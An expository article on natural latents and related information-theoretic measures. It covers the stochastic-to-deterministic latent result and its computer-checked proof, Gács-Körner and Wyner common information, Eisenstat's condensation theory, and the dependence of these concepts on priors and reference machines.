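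A reader gave an everyday example in a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell (∃ means "there exists"). The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether a person in the room has goosebumps. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror from the person's skin, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin. But neither observation reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures at which goosebumps appear.

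Stochastic natural latents are not unique, even up to isomorphism. In the three-bit example, add a fourth fair bit R that is independent of X1 and X2. The pair (S, R) satisfies the stochastic conditions exactly, because neither X1 nor X2 gives any information about R. S alone also satisfies them, but it leaves one bit of uncertainty about (S, R). The same construction works with any amount of irrelevant noise.

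The guarantee of translation is correspondingly weaker. The older theorem, as *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates it, also assumes the two latents are independent of each other given the observables. Then, once someone knows Bob's latent, the observables give no further information about Alice's, though her latent may still contain noise that his does not determine. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout their first paper. They had kept the stochastic version because they feared deterministic natural latents might be too rare to apply to real systems.

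That fear would be unfounded if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one. In the exact case it does, and the proof is constructive. If Λ is an exact stochastic natural latent, any two values x1 and x2 that can occur together must imply the same probabilities for Λ. This list of probabilities is a new latent, D. Either observable alone is enough to calculate D, so D is redundant.

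D also mediates between X1 and X2. They are independent given Λ, and they stay independent given both Λ and D because D is a function of each one separately. Once D is known, learning Λ doesn't change what to expect of X1 and X2, so they are independent given D alone. In the mirror example, D has one value for the probable temperatures when the mirror is foggy and another for those when it is clear, so it amounts to whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the mirror fogs.

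This argument fails when the conditions hold only approximately, because x1 and x2 then imply slightly different probabilities for Λ. These small differences could add up over a long series of overlapping values. The question is whether a stochastic natural latent with small errors guarantees a deterministic one with small errors too.

### A failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for an answer in April 2025. That August they announced their own proof, in the post that prompted the comment about the foggy mirror. They claimed that if two observables have a stochastic natural latent to within ε, they have a deterministic one to within roughly 9ε.

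The proof began with *resampling*, which replaces the latent with a new one drawn at random from its distribution given X2. X1 then gives no information about the new latent beyond what X2 gives, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a companion post, claimed to show that the other redundancy condition still held with a limited error. The next step in the main proof was to look for a latent that was at least as good on every condition and could not be improved on one without getting worse on another. Values of that latent with overlapping distributions could be merged without making any condition worse, which left a deterministic latent.

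Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof, hoping to improve the bound, and after about 20 hours found that the resampling step was invalid. Lorell then helped them strengthen their counterexamples until they showed that the error from this step could be unbounded (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*). The September 2025 paper had relied on the result to justify leaving out stochastic latents. That justification no longer had a proof, but the paper's theorems did not depend on it.

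Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, showed that the step works when errors are measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it is always finite and does not depend on the order of the distributions. The result does not restore the original claim, which is about errors measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

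Harwood and Gillen then tested the claim numerically. They compared the best deterministic latent's total error across the three conditions with the best stochastic latent's. When each observable had two possible values, the ratio never exceeded about 1.82, and searches with three values each gave about 1.79. For two fair bits with varying correlation, they came close to a proof but did not show that the stochastic latent they had found was the best overall.

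They also tried to prove the general case using latents that are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1;X2). Copies of X1 and X2 have no mediation error, and their redundancy errors are H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) respectively. The best deterministic latent therefore has an error no larger than the smallest of these three numbers. This would prove the general case if stochastic latents could never do much better, but a reader's counterexample shows that they can. Its simplest form is the three-bit example, where all three numbers equal 1 bit and S has no error.

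*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now opens with a link to a new proof, which Lorell announced in August 2026. He spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof shows that, for every distribution over two observables with finitely many possible values, some deterministic function of the observables has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent.

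The constant factor applies to the total error because the individual errors may not all stay small. Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. A stochastic latent that copies X1 in 1 per cent of cases, and is otherwise blank, reduces the mediation error from 0.531 bits to 0.526 but adds 0.005 bits of redundancy error. Any deterministic function that reduces the mediation error adds at least 0.47 bits of redundancy error, about a hundred times as much. A constant latent has a total error nearly as low as the stochastic latent's, but its mediation error is slightly larger.

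Another researcher had written his own formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement. He connected Lorell's proof to it and ran the result through a stricter checker than Lean's usual one. This makes it unlikely that the computer verified a different, easier claim by mistake. But Lorell did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose and described the proof as unfit for human readers. Confidence in the result therefore rests on the formal statement and the checking software, and the proof has so far given little insight into why the result is true.

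Contributors have since reported reducing C to 96, and have extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. One contributor has reported that C cannot be lower than 1.948, slightly above the largest ratio in the earlier searches. Guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits requires a stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.00006 bits if C is 1,771, or about 0.001 bits if C is 96. If the true constant is close to 2, as the numerical evidence suggests, 0.05 bits would be enough.

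## What can be done when no variable meets both conditions?

The two flips of the coin from the bag have no exact natural latent, and most real data have the same problem to some degree. Two measures from the 1970s quantify how far a pair of observables is from having one. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* divides the shared information among several latents instead of relying on a single one.

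### The largest redundant variable and the smallest mediator

In the three-bit example, the information that X1 and X2 have in common is plainly the entropy of S. Information theorists extended this idea to other pairs in two ways. Péter Gács and János Körner proposed the first in 1973. Their *common information* is the entropy of the largest variable that is a function of each observable alone:

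C_GK = max H(Q), over all Q with H(Q|X1) = H(Q|X2) = 0.

This is the largest redundant variable of the previous section. Gács and Körner arrived at it from a communication problem. One person receives a long sequence of values of X1, and another receives the matching values of X2. Without talking to each other, both must compute the same string of bits, with a chance of error that vanishes as the sequences grow. They can extract at most C_GK bits per pair of values. Half a century later, *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) gave a shorter proof of this result.

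So more data of this kind does not help. As Carol's batches of flips grew, it became easier to summarise them in the same way, because every flip depended on one bias. In Gács and Körner's problem, each pair is drawn independently of the others, so a longer sequence contains no common cause to estimate more precisely.

Aaron Wyner's version, from 1975, is the least information about the observables that a mediator can contain:

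C_W = min I(X1,X2;Q), over all Q with I(X1;X2|Q) = 0.

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) describes two practical problems whose answer is this quantity, C_W. In the first, two machines that cannot communicate must print sequences of X1 and X2 with the right joint distribution. Each machine has its own source of randomness, and both receive the same random bits. C_W is the smallest number of shared bits per pair that makes this possible. In the second, a sender writes one file that two readers share and one private file for each reader. The first reader must recover X1 and the second X2. C_W is the smallest possible size of the shared file when the three files together are as short as possible.

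An identity connects both measures to the errors of a latent. For any latent Q,

I(X1,X2;Q) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Q) + I(Q;X1|X2) + I(Q;X2|X1).

The left-hand side is the information Q contains about the observables. On the right are the mutual information, minus the mediation error, plus the two redundancy errors in their stochastic form. Gács and Körner allow only latents with no redundancy error, so their measure cannot exceed the mutual information. Wyner allows only latents with no mediation error, so his cannot fall below it:

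C_GK ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C_W.

Either measure equals the mutual information if and only if the largest redundant variable also mediates between the observables, as *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) notes. All three quantities are therefore equal if and only if the observables have an exact natural latent.

One half of this is immediate, since if C_GK equals the mutual information, the identity implies that the mediation error is zero. The other half is harder to prove because the mediator in Wyner's definition may contain its own randomness. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) proved the missing step in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*. They call a pair "perfectly resolvable" if it has what Wentworth and Lorell would call an exact deterministic natural latent, and they showed that one exists whenever an exact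 stochastic one does. This result was published 13 years before Wentworth and Lorell offered their bounty for the approximate case.

### Two bits that disagree one time in ten

Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of it with a 10 per cent chance of error. All four combinations of values can occur, so any variable that can be computed from X1 alone and also from X2 alone must be constant, and C_GK is 0. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

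For Wyner's measure, suppose that both observables are noisy copies of a hidden fair bit W, each with an independent error rate a. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this to 0.1 gives a ≈ 0.053. W explains all the dependence between the observables. The information it contains about them is their joint entropy minus the entropy that remains given W, which is

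1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) ≈ 0.87 bits.

Wyner proved that no mediator for this pair contains less information about it than W does. W is not a function of the observables. When they agree, W matches them 99.7 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The table shows the three measures at other rates of disagreement, in bits.

| Disagreement | Gács-Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
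|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 0.505 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gács and Körner's measure drops from 1 bit to 0 if any disagreement is possible, however rare, while Wyner's declines smoothly. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) confirms that this contrast holds for distributions in general. The exact conditions for a natural latent are brittle in the same way as Gács and Körner's measure.

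### The range where the conditions conflict

If a latent contains k bits of information about the observables X1 and X2, its total redundancy error minus its mediation error equals k − I(X1;X2). Adding a bit to the latent must therefore lower the mediation error, raise the total redundancy error, or do both, with the changes adding up to one bit.

If a latent has fewer than C_GK bits, adding shared information can lower its mediation error without any loss of redundancy. If it has more than C_W bits, discarding information can lower its redundancy error without leaving any dependence unexplained. A latent with more than C_GK bits has some redundancy error, and a latent with fewer than C_W bits has some mediation error, so any latent between the two sizes fails both conditions.

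For the two bits that disagree one time in ten, this range runs from 0 to 0.87 bits. A constant is perfectly redundant but has a mediation error of 0.53 bits. The hidden bit W mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of 0.17 bits for each observable, or 0.34 in total. A latent that reveals W on a random half of occasions and is blank on the rest averages the errors of the two, with 0.27 bits of mediation error and 0.17 bits of redundancy error in total. The definition of a natural latent gives no reason to prefer any of these, so someone has to decide how much of each error to accept.

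Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran studied the whole set of achievable compromises. They plotted each latent as a point in three dimensions, one for the mediation error and one for each stochastic redundancy error. The *region of tension* contains these points and every point with larger errors. It touches all three axes, because a constant or a copy of either observable always makes two of the errors zero. It contains the origin only if the pair has an exact natural latent. Unlike Gács and Körner's measure, the region changes only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. They studied it for use in cryptography, where it limits how efficiently two people with correlated random values can convert them into values with a different correlation without either learning too much.

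*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, a post about natural latents, describes the same range but measures a latent by its entropy. It concludes that an approximate natural latent exists exactly when the range is small. This is true only if the largest redundant variable is allowed to be approximately redundant. If redundancy must be exact, the bits that disagree 1 per cent of the time are a counterexample. Their range runs from 0 to 0.99 bits, but a copy of X1 meets both conditions to within 0.08 bits.

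The gap between Wyner's measure and the mutual information is a better guide. By the identity, this gap is the smallest total stochastic redundancy error that any mediator can have. It is 0.07 bits when the two bits disagree 1 per cent of the time and 0.34 bits when they disagree 10 per cent. Lorell's computer-checked theorem guarantees a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant multiple of the gap.

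### One latent is too few for three observables

With more than two observables, a natural latent can fail to exist for another reason. Let S, T, N1, N2 and N3 be independent fair bits, and let

X1 = (S, T, N1), X2 = (S, T, N2), X3 = (S, N3).

X1, X2 and X3 might describe the weather in three towns, where S is the season and T is whether it is raining in a valley that contains only the first two. Each observable determines its bits exactly. S fails the conditional independence condition by a full bit, because it leaves the dependence between X1 and X2 through T unexplained. The pair (S, T) explains all the dependence, but X3 gives no information about T, so the pair fails the redundancy condition by a full bit.

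*The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) extends Wyner's measure from two variables to any number by looking for one latent that makes them all independent. In the example, the smallest such latent is (S, T). It is also a natural latent under the weaker form of redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell allow, because any two towns together reveal both bits. But it combines the valley's rain with the season, although the rain has nothing to do with the third town.

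Condensation keeps the two separate. Eisenstat calls the observables *given variables* and allows a separate latent for every group of them. Three given variables form seven groups: three single variables, three pairs and all three together. The latent for group J, written Y_J, *contributes* to the variables in J and to no others. Many of the latents may be constants, which is equivalent to leaving them out. The only firm requirement is that the latents contributing to a given variable together determine it.

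Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who has written about the theory after conversations with Eisenstat, explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk has to fetch all of it even for a simple question. Giving each question its own notebook avoids this, but the clerk then fetches the same information more than once when a visitor combines questions.

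The mathematical version replaces the amount of text with entropy. For a group A of given variables, the *conditioned score* is

score(A) = Σ H(Y_J | all Y_K with K larger than J and containing it),

where the sum covers every J that shares at least one member with A. The conditioning reflects the order of reading. Any latent with a broader reach than Y_J is already on the clerk's desk, so Y_J only needs to add what the broader ones leave open. If rain were more common in winter, for example, someone who had already read S could encode T in less than 1 bit on average. Eisenstat also defines a *simple score*, which adds up the entropies without this conditioning and is never lower.

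No set of latents can score below H(X_A), the joint entropy of the variables in A, because the latents the clerk fetches determine those variables. A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every group A. The table gives the scores for four ways to organise the weather in the three towns. It omits X2 where X1 and X2 have the same scores.

| Latents | X1 | X3 | X1 and X2 | X1 and X3 | All three |
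|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S for all towns, T for the first two, and N1, N2, N3 for one each | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| (S, T) for all towns, and N1, N2, N3 for one each | 3 | **3** | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| S for all towns, and the rest of each town's bits on its own | 3 | 2 | **5** | 4 | **6** |
| each town's bits on their own | 3 | 2 | **6** | **5** | **8** |
| Minimum possible | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Bold type marks scores above the minimum. The first arrangement is a perfect condensation. The second puts the smallest mediator at the top, which makes the clerk read an extra bit when someone asks only about the third town. The third puts the largest redundant variable at the top, so the clerk reads T twice when someone asks about both towns in the valley.

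The excess over the minimum has two parts, which correspond to mediation and redundancy. The first is the dependence among the latents that the broader latents do not explain. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the relevant latents given the variables in A. Neither part can be negative, so both are zero in a perfect condensation. Any one of the variables that a latent contributes to then determines that latent, and latents are independent of one another given the broader latents they share.

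### How far two good condensations must agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. For any group J of those variables, take all of Alice's latents that contribute to every member of J, and do the same for Bob. Eisenstat proved that each collection determines the other.

The argument applies the theorem about mediators and redundant variables to latents instead of observables. Take the group containing X1 and X2, and one of Bob's latents that contributes to both.

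1. Bob's condensation is perfect, so his latent is a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone.
2. Alice's latents for X1 determine X1, and her latents for X2 determine X2. Either set therefore determines Bob's latent.
3. Her two sets are independent given the latents they have in common, because her condensation is also perfect.
4. The common latents are therefore a mediator between the two sets, and Bob's latent is redundant over them, so by the theorem the common latents determine it.

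For larger groups, one repeats the last two steps with each further variable.

The theorem concerns whole collections because individual latents need not match. In the three towns, Bob could replace T with a bit T′ that is 1 when S and T differ and 0 when they are the same. T′ is a fair bit independent of S, and S and T′ together determine T. Bob's scores are as good as Alice's for every group. But without S, T and T′ give no information about each other. Alice and Bob agree on the season, and on the season and the rain taken together, but Alice has a concept of rain, while Bob has a concept of whether the rain is typical for the season.

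For imperfect condensations, the inequality from the previous section gives a bound. If Z is Bob's latent, then the uncertainty about Z given Alice's common latents is at most

H(Z|X1) + H(Z|X2) + I(Alice's latents for X1; Alice's latents for X2 | those in common).

The first two terms are the errors in determining Z from the given variables, and the third measures the unexplained dependence in Alice's condensation. Eisenstat's general theorem has the same two kinds of terms and allows any number of groups of variables in place of X1 and X2. Choosing these groups carefully can exclude Alice's irrelevant latents, but it adds more error terms.

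In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) gives conditions under which the bound is tight enough to be useful. In an *almost perfect condensation*, there are not too many latents, and any sufficiently large part of the variables that a latent contributes to nearly determines that latent. Collections of latents that include all the broader ones must also be nearly independent given what they have in common. If, in addition, no two latents contribute to nearly the same variables, he expects a one-to-one match between Alice's latents and Bob's. Without this last condition, he still concludes that a small set of Alice's latents nearly determines each of Bob's. He describes these consequences informally, without a written proof, and says that many of the choices in the definition are somewhat arbitrary.

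Eisenstat's example uses a bag of dice with unknown biases. Each given variable is the sum of one roll of each of two dice, and each die is used in many of the sums. The latents are the biases, and each contributes to the sums that involve its die. Enough sums together reveal both dice's biases, but no single sum determines a bias even approximately, so a definition that required one variable to determine the latent would miss these biases. He calls the example "a bit" artificial and would like better ones.

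He also describes cases in which latents can't be matched one to one. One example is a point that moves one step up or down at random every second. One summary of its path records its position at the halfway time, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another records its position at slightly different times. Both separate past from future equally well, since the position at any moment contains everything about the past that helps predict what follows. But no latent in one summary has an exact counterpart in the other. Eisenstat expects each position in one summary to follow, roughly, from a few positions in the other. A picture of a tree has a similar problem, because the shape of a branch and the shape of the whole tree are hard to separate when a few large branches make up most of the tree.

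### Comparison with natural latents

A natural latent is a special case of a condensation. Let Λ be a natural latent to within ε. The condensation uses Λ as the latent for all the given variables and gives each variable Xi a private latent equal to Xi itself. For any group A, the conditioned score is H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xi|Λ) over the members of A. Mediation limits that sum to H(X_A|Λ) + ε, and redundancy means that Λ adds at most ε bits to the information in A's variables. Every score is therefore within 2ε of its minimum. The theorem on perfect condensations also implies that any two exact natural latents over the same variables determine each other.

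Conversely, one can take a good condensation, choose some of the given variables, and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them. The result is approximately a natural latent under the weaker form of redundancy. In the example, this gives (S, T) both for all three towns and for the first two alone. For the first two, (S, T) also meets the stronger condition, because both bits can be determined from either town.

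For exactly two variables, a perfect condensation exists only if some variable meets both conditions, because the latent that contributes to both must mediate between them and be a function of each. The two bits that disagree one time in ten therefore have no perfect condensation. Without a shared latent, the score for both bits together is 2, above the minimum of 1.47. Making X1 the shared latent lowers that score to 1.47 but raises the score for X2 alone from 1 to 1.47. Condensation helps instead when different groups of variables share different things.

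A shared latent also can't capture some kinds of dependence among three variables. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no nonconstant latent can be a function of each. Encoding the three bits separately takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is 2. If a latent for all three stores two of them instead, describing any single one takes 2 bits.

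Condensation uses short descriptions, which the definition of natural latents does not. A set of latents is good if a reader can answer questions by reading few bits. But condensation measures bits by Shannon entropy, so the definition needs no reference machine and the theorem on agreement contains no additive constant.

### What reviewers made of it

Demski regards this combination as the theory's main attraction. He points out that the shortest program for some data may be an unintelligible mess, because brevity is the only criterion, though proponents of program length tend to imagine it as something like an elegant scientific theory. Requiring short answers to many different questions forces the description into parts that are useful separately. He also notes that natural latents leave out whatever belongs to one variable alone, while condensation has to store it somewhere. A condensation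 is therefore a way to organise all the data, rather than an abstraction of it like a natural latent.

A reader of Demski's review objected that one notebook for each question would always count as perfect. That is true when questions are asked one at a time. As the last arrangement in the table shows, separate notebooks fail when two or more questions are asked together, unless the variables are independent. A harder practical objection is that the theory provides a way to grade a set of latents but no way to find one. The number of possible groups roughly doubles with each new variable, so 50 variables have more than 10^15 possible groups.

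When no arrangement has the lowest score for every group, someone must also decide which questions matter more. Demski describes the overall score as an average over the questions that visitors are likely to ask. In the perfect case, the frequencies of the questions make no difference, because the same latents are best for all of them. In the imperfect case, an office that mostly gets questions about the third town should keep T out of the top notebook, while an office that rarely gets them can leave it there.

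Eisenstat's attempts to widen the theory introduce another choice. Suppose the given variables are the colours of points in an image, and a latent describes the shape of a region. A hundred points spread across the region reveal more about its shape than a hundred points in one corner, so counting points is a poor test of whether a group reveals the latent. He therefore lets the theorist specify which groups of variables count as nearly covering a latent's own group. He says it would be more satisfying if that specification were approximately unique.

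The theory also begins from the given variables, as natural latents begin from the observables. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoided the word "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. Demski prefers to think of the given variables as questions that someone cares about, and on that reading the resulting concepts are objective relative to those questions. If someone treats the first two towns as a single variable, (S, T, N1, N2), that variable and X3 have an exact natural latent, S. The valley's rain then contributes to only one given variable, so it belongs with the noise in the new condensation, even though the weather is the same.

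## What replaces the reference machine when Shannon information is used?

Natural latents and condensation need a probability distribution instead of a programming language, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their labels. Two distributions over the same observables can have different natural latents.

### Renaming the values

Suppose a one-to-one function g gives every value x of X a new name, x′ = g(x). Then

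P(x′) = P(x) for every x, so

H(X′) = Σ P(x′) log₂(1/P(x′)) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)) = H(X).

The same argument applies to the joint entropy of several variables, and both errors of a latent are sums and differences of entropies. The mediation error I(X1;X2|Λ) is H(X1,Λ) + H(X2,Λ) − H(X1,X2,Λ) − H(Λ), and the redundancy error H(Λ|X1) is H(X1,Λ) − H(X1). Renaming the values of X1, X2 and Λ therefore leaves both errors exactly the same, with no additive constant.

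Program length, unlike Shannon information, can change when strings are renamed. For example, a renaming of million-bit strings could swap the string of all zeros with the record of a million coin flips. On any ordinary reference machine, the shortest program for what was the all-zeros string would grow by almost a million bits, and the shortest program for what was the coin-flip record would shrink by about as much.

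The renaming has to act on each variable separately, because a function that mixes X1 and X2 produces new observables. The values must also be discrete, since the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units.

### Where the probabilities come from

With Shannon information, what counts as a natural latent depends on the probability distribution. Suppose two envelopes each hold a red card. If someone chose one card at random and matched the other to it, the colour is an exact natural latent. If two people chose the colours by separate coin flips, the only natural latent is a constant. Both processes can produce two red cards, so the cards alone don't determine which case applies. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) makes the general point that Shannon's entire theory assumes that the distribution of the source is available in advance.

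The probability distribution can come from physical frequencies. This works well for dice, coins and other processes that repeat many times, provided people agree on what counts as a repetition. It works badly for rich data. Suppose a researcher has 50 pairs of photographs and no photograph appears twice. Under the raw frequencies, either member of a pair then determines the other, so the whole first photograph is an exact natural latent, even if someone paired the photographs at random. To avoid this result, the researcher has to give some probability to combinations that never occurred, and the frequencies alone don't determine how much.

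Wentworth and Lorell replace the reference machine with an agent's beliefs, and their agents may disagree about anything outside the chosen observables. On this reading, a natural latent depends on what someone believes. This causes no problem when evidence has already led everyone to the same predictions, as with the temperature of a gas. When their predictions differ, two people can correctly identify different natural latents from the same observables.

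A *universal prior* is meant to supply one starting distribution for everybody. Solomonoff's version gives a string b the weight

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p that makes the reference machine U print a string beginning with b, leaving out programs that merely add bits to one that already does so. Roughly, this is the chance of getting b by feeding U coin flips as its program. Strings with short programs get most of the weight.

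The reference machine reappears in the subscript. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the consequence with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald observed so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", which means green if already observed and blue otherwise. On some universal machines, "all emeralds are grue" has a shorter program than "all emeralds are green", even though the green hypothesis seems simpler.

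Such a machine is easy to build. Let V run the same programs as U but flip every output bit after the tenth. V is still universal, because U can print any string with those bits flipped. The two machines give the same probability to every string of up to ten bits, but their predictions for the eleventh bit are opposite. If U gives a 99 per cent probability that the eleventh bit is zero, V gives a 99 per cent probability that it is one.

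### How fast the machine's influence fades

Defenders of universal priors reply that the disagreement disappears with more data. If V's interpreter for U takes c bits, the argument behind the invariance theorem also shows that

λ_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · λ_U(x) for every string x.

Used as a code, V's prior therefore never needs more than c bits beyond what U's prior needs, however long the data. Solomonoff's standard bound makes a similar comparison with the truth. If a computable distribution μ generates the data, then

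Σ E[D(μ‖λ_U) for the next bit] ≤ K_U(μ) + constant,

where the sum runs over all the bits that will ever arrive, E is the average over data from μ, and K_U(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on U. An infinite sum of non-negative errors can stay below a fixed number only if the errors shrink towards zero. Changing the machine changes K_U(μ) by a constant at most.

For example, suppose a 50-bit program on U prints an endless regular sequence. A forecaster who uses U's prior makes at most 50 forecasts that give the true next bit a probability of one half or less. If V needs a 232-bit interpreter for U, a forecaster who uses V's prior makes at most 282 such forecasts. The bound limits the number of these forecasts but not when they occur.

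Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to another problem, that no program can compute a universal prior. The usual answer is to use a computable approximation, but approximations to different universal priors do not always converge. The guarantee of eventual agreement therefore doesn't apply to forecasters who could actually exist. Neth also notes that the predictions depend on how someone encodes a real situation, such as the state of the stock market, as a string of bits.

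*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short string one can always choose a machine that predicts any continuation. It proposes putting existing knowledge, even all of science, in front of the string, so that the short string becomes the end of a very long one. This helps if someone fixes the machine before collecting the knowledge, but it doesn't help against every machine, because the bit-reversing trick works at any position. A machine that starts reversing bits after the billionth has the same prior as U throughout a billion-bit preface, and specifying that position takes only a few dozen bits. One can reasonably dismiss such a machine as contrived, but that is a judgement about machines, which the preface was supposed to make unnecessary.

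For a single object, there may be no further data to wait for. If we avoid choosing a prior by giving the object probability 1, every entropy is zero. When the object is a novel and its chapters are the observables, the chapters are then trivially independent and every function of them is a constant. Under the two conditions, the chapters have nothing in common, even if they all have the same characters. To detect anything they share, we have to treat the novel as one of many possible novels and assign each a probability. Kolmogorov's measure needs no such distribution, which he counted as an advantage in a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote.

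### Two agents who almost agree

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have exactly the same distribution over the observables. Wentworth and Lorell describe their results as robust to approximation, by which they mean errors in mediation and redundancy. Wentworth had already shown in a June 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, that small differences between the two distributions can be disastrous.

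His example is a channel that carries a million bits. X1 is the input, chosen uniformly at random, and X2 is the output. In the distribution P0 the channel works, so X2 = X1. In Q0 it is broken, and X2 is a million random bits unrelated to the input. Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob is almost sure that it is broken:

P = (1 − 2^(−50)) · P0 + 2^(−50) · Q0 for Alice,

Q = 2^(−50) · P0 + (1 − 2^(−50)) · Q0 for Bob.

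Alice expects the input and output to match, and she gives each matching pair about 2^50 times the probability Bob gives it, so the divergence of her distribution from his is about 50 bits. Bob expects a mismatch and gives each mismatched pair about 2^50 times the probability Alice gives it, so the divergence of his distribution from hers is also about 50 bits.

For Alice, the whole input X1 is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 determines it unless the channel is broken. That possibility adds about 2^(−50) × 1,000,000 bits of uncertainty, or roughly a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is an approximate natural latent, because the observables share only about a billionth of a bit of information in his distribution.

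| Agent | Latent | Mediation error | Larger redundancy error | Information in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X1 | 0 | 0.000000001 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Bob | a constant | 0.000000001 bits | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can recover Alice's million bits from Bob's constant. With N-bit strings and a mixing weight of 2^(−M), the distributions diverge by about M bits, the errors are about N/2^M, and the latents differ by N bits. If N is 2^(M/2), the errors approach zero as M grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially. So no theorem can limit the difference between two agents' natural latents to a fixed multiple of the divergence between their distributions.

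Several readers doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment can overturn a neuroscientist's whole picture of the brain, and that her concepts should then change too. Another compared the example to a phase change, where a small cause has a large effect. A third argued that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the world, and that two AI systems trained on slightly different data probably would not. The arithmetic supports this last objection. Fifty bits is little compared with two million bits of data, but it corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one, and Alice and Bob hold opposite beliefs with that much confidence.

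The example is more troubling for a universal prior, in which each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. If the description of a working channel is 50 bits shorter than that of a broken one on one reference machine, and 50 bits longer on another, the two machines' priors over these hypotheses are almost exactly Alice's and Bob's. The invariance theorem easily allows a 50-bit difference between ordinary machines. Changing the machine can therefore replace a million-bit natural latent with an empty one before any data arrive.

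Evidence would soon settle this particular dispute. If Bob compared the first 100 bits of the input and output and they all matched, his odds that the channel worked would rise by a factor of 2^100, and he would be as sure of it as Alice.

### Choosing a latent that both agents can use

One of the three remedies the post considers is to measure the distance between distributions differently, since a small Kullback-Leibler divergence evidently doesn't make them similar in the relevant sense. Wentworth is reluctant to do this because he wants to connect the theory to thermodynamics, where that divergence fits naturally. Another remedy is to assume a single true distribution that both agents try to approximate, although neither can observe all of it. This would restore the agreement by assumption and would not explain where the true distribution comes from.

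The remaining remedy is to place stricter requirements on the latent. Wentworth constructs his candidate by resampling each observable given the others. For Bob, the result is almost always noise, but it has a tiny chance of containing the real input or output. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they give, but what a given value implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 Wentworth added a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound grows with the number of observables, and he called it "mediocre".

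In the channel example, a simpler latent works for both agents. It is the message if the input and output match, and blank if they don't. Someone who sees only one observable is unsure only whether the other matches, and both agents are so sure of the answer that they have less than 10^(−13) bits of uncertainty about the latent. The latent also explains practically all the dependence between the observables. Alice expects a message and Bob expects a blank, but they can share the concept "the message, if it got through". Even someone who thought the channel equally likely to be working or broken would have only 1 bit of uncertainty about the latent after seeing either the input or the output.

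*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, a post from August 2024, is about latents like this, which stay natural when the weights in a mixture change. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. It proves that such a latent is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. But the two original conditions don't require Bob to use the robust latent. His constant also satisfies them to within a billionth of a bit, so Alice can't assume he has her concept.

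*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a post of June 2026, describes the brittleness of Gács and Körner's common information as "essentially the tiny-mixtures problem". The two problems differ, however. Allowing a small tolerance fixes the brittleness, because a shared bit with 1 per cent noise still has an approximate natural latent. The tiny-mixtures problem remains in the channel example even though the latents there already satisfy the approximate conditions.

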